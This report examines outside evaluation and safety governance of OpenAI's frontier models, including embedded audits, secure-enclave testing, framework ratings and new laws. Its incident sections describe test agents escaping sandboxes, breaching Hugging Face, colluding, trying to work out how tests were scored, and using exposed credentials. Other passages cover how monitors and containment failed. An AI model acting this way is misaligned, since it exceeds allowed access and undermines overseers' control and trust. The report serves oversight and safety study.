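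OpenAI had some experience of embedded work by then, because outside researchers had reviewed its internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that their agreement limited them to a broad public summary and didn't let them independently disclose redactions.

### The November agreements

OpenAI announced the four pilots on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on passages from that announcement quoted by thezvi, and on the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

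| Assessor | Task | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions; Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions |
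| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run; METR sets its own priorities within it | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents | Its own report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
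| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training, find faults and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, although the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work comes closest to the white-box access that outside evaluators lacked in January. It is also the least like an independent assessment, and thezvi compared it to contract work for OpenAI. He relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The most detailed study of the internals of OpenAI's models will therefore mainly serve the company's own researchers. That could still do a lot for safety, but it gives the public less to rely on.

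Apollo's terms are unusually detailed about what it can't see or publish. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that OpenAI agreed not to hide data just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to.

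If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI for a statement. If the records were unavailable and OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report that the monitor had been off.

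Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. This right is better than terms that keep even the redactions secret, because a reader who learns that OpenAI withheld the evidence for one of Apollo's four main questions can discount that answer and still trust the others.

Transluce can request more access as it works, and it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It isn't accepting payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

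Under the terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. The Preparedness Framework describes no such route for outsiders. The committee can halt a release, and for this pilot at least, outside findings can reach it without going through executives first. But since Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, the public might never learn what the committee knew about them.

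### How far this falls short of an employee's access

WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

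Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over the investigation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI approves the members of some teams, chooses whom they interview and sets different terms for each organisation. Different terms are reasonable in themselves, because a team that studies training data needs different access from one that reviews tests. It is also hard to object to OpenAI approving assessors if it screens them only for security risks and conflicts of interest.

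The choice of interviewees is more worrying. Even without meaning to deceive, a company could pick people who know the official procedure well and have never had to work around it. An assessor who hears only from them could describe the procedure accurately and still be wrong about what happens in practice.

METR had also asked for more in an October proposal quoted by Mother Jones, writing that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than this proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment.

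Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the arrangement. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. WXPR reports that he called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had heard outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He worried that the firings, justified or not, would make other employees more reluctant to speak to assessors.

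OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told WXPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. These statements may be true, but they don't address the complaint that Altman had promised something else.

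The most serious gap for a preparedness framework, which thezvi identified, is that none of the four pilots is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could finish the agreed work without learning whether the company had applied its thresholds correctly or halted development when its rules required it to. The closest planned work is Transluce's follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which should include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model.

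thezvi nonetheless welcomed the pilots, since the partners are credible and the investigations useful. He thought nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, although ITPro describes the company as responding to political pressure and quotes its statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord.

### AVERI's assurance levels

Access levels describe what evaluators receive. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed a separate scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage, who formerly led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, launched the institute in January 2026. In its founding framework, AVERI defines a frontier AI audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's claims about safety and security. The auditor also compares the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards,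 and must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 audits examine particular systems for a limited time, while AAL-4 verification is continuous and designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. An auditor could spend two weeks reading a model's internal activity and still fail to notice that the company had supplied the wrong version. OpenAI's November pilots probably belong near the bottom of the assurance scale, because they last for weeks or months and the assessors depend on OpenAI for most of what they see. That is acceptable for a first attempt, but a favourable report doesn't prove that the company had nothing to hide.

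AVERI also has a stricter rule on money than most evaluators. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MINT Research reports that, for auditing on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested a pooled industry fund or a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. That rule would remove much of auditors' incentive to please clients, since clients couldn't choose them again for being lenient.

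### Testing a model with questions the developer can't see

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. When they test a closed model over the internet, they send the questions to the developer's computers in readable form. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but developers almost never share the weights.

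Google DeepMind and AVERI published a way round this problem on 27 August 2026. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Both sides first approved the code that would run there. The hardware then produced a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, that it was running the approved code. The encrypted questions and the model's weights entered the enclave only after that. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

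Each side also wanted to keep parts of its own code secret, which made approval difficult. They solved this by letting either side hide sections of code that could call only operations from an approved list, none of which could send anything over a network. AVERI could therefore approve code it couldn't read and still have good reason to think its questions wouldn't leak.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, on unused questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content.

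Google DeepMind and its partners acknowledged several weaknesses. Some of Google's proprietary code remained outside the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. The model also fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. The computing overhead was probably under 5%, based on the chip maker's measurements, but the legal agreements and code review took a lot of work.

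The pilot protected AVERI's questions, but AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score. The pilot was also designed to hide the model's weights from AVERI, so it didn't give AVERI deeper access to the model.

Private questions would be most valuable for tests that a developer or a government expects to repeat on every new model. Google DeepMind's researchers singled out cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. Testing what models know about nuclear weapons is another possible use, since the necessary knowledge is classified. A government could in principle put classified questions to a model without showing them to the developer, but it would probably insist that someone else verify the enclave.

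## Testing incidents and the revisions that followed

To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers usually have to remove some of its safeguards, and sometimes they connect it to the internet. If the model then acts outside the test, the testers may have removed the safeguards that would normally have stopped it.

A sealed environment reduces this danger, but a model may fail there because it can't download a common tool, an obstacle that wouldn't stop a criminal. Sealing also works only if it is configured correctly. In July 2026, models went beyond their intended limits in tests run by three organisations.

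| Who ran the test | Intended boundary | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No internet access | Agents got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents |
| UK AISI | Internet access allowed, but attacks only on simulated networks | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers |
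| Irregular | No internet access | A model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target | Irregular notified OpenAI |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July that automated attackers had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model still in development. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible. The models found weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure and used them to get online. They then identified Hugging Face as a place that might hold helpful data, broke in, and gained access to a limited set of data and several accounts.

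METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

Giving a model an impossible task is a reasonable way to test whether it will say it can't complete it. But a persistent model may keep looking for other ways to complete the task, so the test needs better containment than an ordinary task does.

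OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes this to the company underestimating what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models in use by employees and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and didn't monitor some other work with tools. OpenAI ran the test to measure how well the models could hack, but it had to guess their ability beforehand to choose the test's protections.

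OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so the replay can't show how well the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

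### UK AISI's open internet connection

UK AISI began its evaluation on 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026), the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't. UK AISI deliberately gave them internet access to download tools, but didn't tell them what else they could or couldn't do with it. The institute identified this omission as a possible cause of what followed.

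Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The server didn't work as intended, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted it. The model was still trying to complete its assigned task, but UK AISI objected because the actions involved real services and weren't necessary for the task.

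The exposed token is a small but worrying detail because it means one company's model could build on the misconduct of another company's model, and a developer that tests only its own models wouldn't see this.

UK AISI noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It did better than OpenAI at this, although the evaluation had already been running for three days.

Earlier tests might have missed such behaviour partly because they included too few runs. UK AISI's published results on its cyber ranges are often based on ten attempts per model. If 10 in every 122 runs contain an unsanctioned action, a set of ten runs will contain none about 43% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because it treats the runs as independent and combines two developers' models. A developer that makes thousands of runs during training would almost certainly encounter the behaviour.

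### Irregular's misconfigured tests

Irregular's models were supposed to find hidden information inside a simulation and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share a name with a real domain, so a model attacked the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. It exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for the site. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no damage beyond that site's own data but had not finished its audit.

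This case is weaker evidence of misbehaviour than the other two, because the model had been told that everything it could reach was a permitted target or at least simulated. A human tester given the same false information might have done the same. But the case is good evidence that a model can cause real damage without trying to escape.

Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents with other companies' models in the same test environment. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its access, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Developers often hire the same few specialist testers, which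 makes results easier to compare but lets one mistake affect several companies.

### What the thresholds and earlier tests had missed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity at two points, release and large-scale internal use. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack was neither. The framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet designated any. Astra, the first model to be designated Critical, was not involved. The thresholds therefore did little to protect outsiders from the test.

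OpenAI's companion framework similarly focuses its risk assessments on models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

The known damage to Hugging Face fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, and a framework about catastrophes doesn't have to prevent every break-in. But a company learns that a model is Critical by testing it, so the first tests may happen before anyone has applied the protections for Critical models. With a sufficiently capable model, this gap could allow a much more serious attack.

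The thresholds also describe models' capabilities, but these incidents depended partly on how the models used those capabilities. The cheating that METR and UK AISI had found in their capability evaluations was a warning sign. Cheating makes scores unreliable and can also indicate that a model will go outside the limits of a test, but OpenAI's framework had no threshold for that tendency.

OpenAI found more problems by letting employees use a model that could work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, reports failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It took this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from their use. That approach is sensible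 for minor failures, but the company would not want to discover a dangerous one on a live system.

Some of the warning signs were not public at the time. In April 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents were told to complete a workbook using only local files. The agents had difficulty sharing the workbook, so one uploaded files to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI disclosed this in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. An outside tester who had known about it in June would have had good reason to check that agents couldn't reach each other or the internet.

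### New rules for hazardous tests

The incidents interrupted outside testing. Irregular paused its evaluations, and UK AISI stopped those related to its incident. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and later resumed them. It reported on 31 August that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review its approach to third-party testing. The subjects of the review make a fairly complete list of what went wrong:

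- which evaluations carry a higher risk, and what their scope is
- when a tester may have internet access or lowered safeguards
- how the tester isolates the environment, handles credentials and monitors the model
- what would make the tester stop, and whom they must tell

A written scope might have prevented some of the actions in UK AISI's test. It wouldn't have helped with Irregular's, where the instructions were clear but the configuration was wrong. To catch that kind of error, a tester needs to check before each run that the model can't get online.

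OpenAI also said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to improve shared practices. Irregular began writing a paper on containment.

The rule on internet access could make tests less independent, because if OpenAI decides whether a tester may connect a model to the internet, it also influences how capable the model appears. A refusal could be a reasonable precaution or a convenient way to get a lower score. Testers could partly avoid the problem by copying useful software into a sealed network beforehand, but they would have to guess what the model might need. If they can't do this, they should at least report which restrictions the developer imposed.

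Notification was slow even when containment was quick. UK AISI discovered its problem on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, and OpenAI published its account the next day. OpenAI introduced a disclosure process on 16 September for incidents found inside the company. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives the deadlines as six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face might not have a fixed deadline.

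OpenAI had reason to formalise its disclosures, as it had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In one case, OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The new process covers this kind of case better, but OpenAI staff still decide what to publish.

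### Safety cases for training

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, citing the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. It said the revision would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. By then it had already changed its research practices, requiring stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code and trying to design its networks so that one compromised service wouldn't be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access.

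Within five weeks, the new arrangements had failed to contain a model. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI had learned of the earlier isolation failure from another company. It paused the training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

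OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, during that pause. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's guidelines apply them earlier: the developer has to justify continuing a reinforcement-learning run, while the model is still changing and no one has proposed releasing it.

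In such an argument, the developer might claim that a run won't harm anyone outside the company. It would support the claim with evidence that the model rarely attempts unauthorised actions, that the sandbox will contain those it does attempt, and that a monitor will catch any that get through. A reviewer can then ask whether the three protections could fail together. For example, if the same cloud service runs both the sandbox and the monitor, one fault might disable both.

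The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out some of the guidelines' recommendations:

- Developers should clean their training data and penalise models that exploit the test environment, so that training doesn't reward cheating.
- They should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run.
- Automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, because the model might learn to hide bad intentions from them.
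- Developers should use intermediate versions of the model to attack the sandbox, after analysing whether this is safe.
- They should store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, and use a monitor that can pause a run automatically.

The recommendation to attack the sandbox raises the original difficulty again, because the developer has to let a capable model try to break out to show that the sandbox holds. Starting with weaker versions of the model helps, but the most important test is still of the version most likely to escape.

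The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI invited comments on them and called safety cases an "aspirational north star", but conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The blogger behind thezvi doubted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines would be enough, but thought that following them fully would be a huge improvement.

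By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its daily operations. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The job gets an identifier, which the software that runs the model checks before producing any output. If a person or a monitor cancels the job, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

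Cutting the 35-second shutdown to zero would have made little difference in the September incident, because about 18 minutes could have passed before a person began to review the alert. Automatic stops matter more because they don't wait for that review, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now halts a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may continue after Control Room cuts off the model. A program that the model had already started might therefore keep running.

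### Reviews at each stage, but no new framework

The stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November allow protections to vary by stage. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it has the least evidence about how a model will behave. As the model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls built into products become more important. The table compares these practices with the rules in version 2.

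| Stage | What version 2 requires | What OpenAI said it was doing by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical | No live internet access in frontier training; an approved safety case for research jobs with agents; constant attempts by its strongest models to break out |
| Use by employees | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use, if a model is High in cybersecurity | A safety review before this stage; monitoring of all internal deployments with tools |
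| Release | Adequate safeguards if a model reaches High | Another safety review; monitoring in most external settings |

The November practices address much of what went wrong in July because they apply before release, even to models that haven't reached Critical. OpenAI can also change them more easily than it can change the framework, which has a formal amendment procedure. In principle, the company could drop the ban on live internet access if the ban slowed research too much, without breaking any rule in version 2.

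OpenAI had not published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, more than three months after announcing it. Outsiders still can't tell which of the new practices OpenAI will turn into commitments, or what it will require of the next Critical model. Some delay is understandable, since the September incident showed that the new safeguards needed work.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that the first such test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found this harder as models improve. That would address a weakness the Hugging Face incident exposed, and would do so before the model became more capable.

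The proposed measure of capability is less convincing. OpenAI would rely on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

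## Ratings, audits and laws that test the frameworks themselves

Outsiders can read a developer's published framework even when they can't inspect its models. Researchers grade these frameworks against shared lists of criteria, and auditors can check whether a company keeps its commitments. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

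### Grading the documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards and security) and governance.

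A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted each criterion by its importance and gave the four headings equal weight. They chose a standard that AI companies don't yet meet, so comparisons between companies are more informative than the absolute scores.

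The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The table gives both sets of results for the twelve companies in the first study.

| Company | Score for the framework, 2025 study | Grade for the framework, 2026 index | Overall grade, 2026 index |
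|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
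| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |

(The index gives OpenAI an overall C in its table and a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.)

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both lists, but the two results are not fully independent. The institute had its own panel do the scoring but used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for frameworks. The order of the top two depends on governance, where Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. Without that heading, OpenAI would have come first, by 33% to 29%. The 2025 study assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten, dropping its pledge to pause. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework.

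### The commonest gaps

Several of the gaps Stelling and colleagues found directly concern outsiders. No company scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk it hadn't already listed, or for using red-teamers' findings in its threat models. OpenAI ran a public contest to find unlisted risks in 2023, but Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for what a framework commits a company to do.

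All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. That fits the approval rights in OpenAI's contracts and suggests that OpenAI is not unusual in keeping them.

No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. When UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours, OpenAI had published no such threshold, so the result couldn't count as a failure under its own rules.

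The companies also don't say what probability of catastrophe they would find unacceptable. OpenAI's text is compatible with accepting a yearly chance of severe harm of either one in a million or one in a hundred.

OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, for its board's oversight committee and for its account of how to draw out a model's full ability. It scored 0% for internal audit, and 50% for external audit because it promises outside checks on its security but not on whether it follows its framework. G42 scored 90% for external audit because it promises a yearly check of compliance.

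OpenAI's 90% for the Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the question the raters asked. Stelling and colleagues asked whether the company had a committee to advise management on risk, and OpenAI plainly does. The Future of Life Institute was more interested in who makes the final decision, and recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group.

### What a good score leaves out

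In a 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues graded how firmly each company promises to stop development if its safeguards prove inadequate. Four companies shared the top score of 50%, including OpenAI, which earned it for its instruction to "halt further development" of a Critical model. When Astra tested that instruction in 2026, OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest. The study had shown that the promise existed, but not how OpenAI would interpret it.

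The researchers cite the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish such results.

A company with excellent private procedures but a short public document will also get a misleadingly low score. The study can't assess quality, so a company could earn full marks for hiring an outside auditor who lacked the expertise to find problems. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

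The index comes somewhat closer to measuring what companies do. Three of the six indicators in its risk assessment section concern outsiders: independent review of the company's own evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. The institute also surveyed the companies, and in 2026 it asked them to describe their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator and whether the evaluator depends on them commercially. Five of the nine companies replied. These questions are an improvement because a count of outside tests would treat a tester that relies on one client for its income the same as one that can afford to lose that client.

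The panel found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. It thought payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence, and other companies disclosed too little about testers' freedom to publish. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment, partly for its varied outside testing, but its grade was only a C+.

OpenAI was also the only company to explain how outside testing relates to its own use of a model. It said the outside tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which is not reassuring. Competitors that didn't address this may do the same or worse.

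The index is a limited measure of conduct because the institute can't verify what companies tell it and assumes that official reports are true. A few indicators also don't measure safety practices, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### Good and bad ideas spread

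Companies read each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, but the two companies' reports are more alike than their oversight arrangements. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had no standing advisory committee like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Instead, its executives shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic has also moved to Risk Reports, partly replacing the arrangement that OpenAI's text parallels.

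Stelling and colleagues estimated how much companies could gain by borrowing more from one another's frameworks. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. G42's yearly compliance audit would be an obvious first provision for OpenAI to borrow. Borrowing would help least with risk analysis, where the best provisions combined would score only 39%, so companies would have to develop better ones themselves.

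Weaker rules can spread in the same way. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements after a rival's dangerous release, and Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. In the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

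### What the laws require

The replacement so far is a set of laws that mostly require companies to publish frameworks and follow them. These laws differ a lot in how far they require companies to involve outsiders.

| Law or code | Main duty on the developer | Role of outsiders | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Write a safety framework and supply it to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with two exceptions | Since August 2025, for companies that sign |
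| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents | The developer discloses what part they played | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report serious incidents | No compulsory audit | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Commission an audit every year and publish a summary | An independent auditor checks compliance | Audits from January 2028 |

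The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. OpenAI signed in summer 2025, CIO Dive reports. The code requires companies to have outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time.

The first exception covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, so that minor updates don't each need a full outside evaluation. The second applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early enough and can't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic because evaluators are scarce, but it could also excuse a company that offers terms no good evaluator would accept.

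In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. SB 53 followed a year later, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law regulating frontier developers. The law largely lets each developer decide what its framework contains. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish a report that covers the role of third-party evaluators, according to TensorFeed, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

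SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise less. A company can earn a better rating by making a precise commitment, but a cautious lawyer will worry more about the fine for breaking it. OpenAI left its halt instruction out of the document it wrote for SB 53, which fits this pattern.

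New York's law is broadly similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois went further when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. MINT Research reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. AVERI, the auditing institute, supported the bill.

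Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and offered developers some protection from lawsuits in return for certification. That would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would make lenient auditors easier to identify.

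### What OpenAI's second framework is for

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the framework that California's SB 53 requires, but it is only the public summary of OpenAI's longer safety and security framework under the EU code. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo as the company responsible under SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland as the company responsible under the EU code.

The document fills a few of the gaps raters had complained about. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weakened promise unless companies explain their changes. OpenAI now commits to publishing material changes to this framework, with reasons, within 30 days. It also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four risk categories, but it doesn't publish the estimates or the level of risk it would accept.

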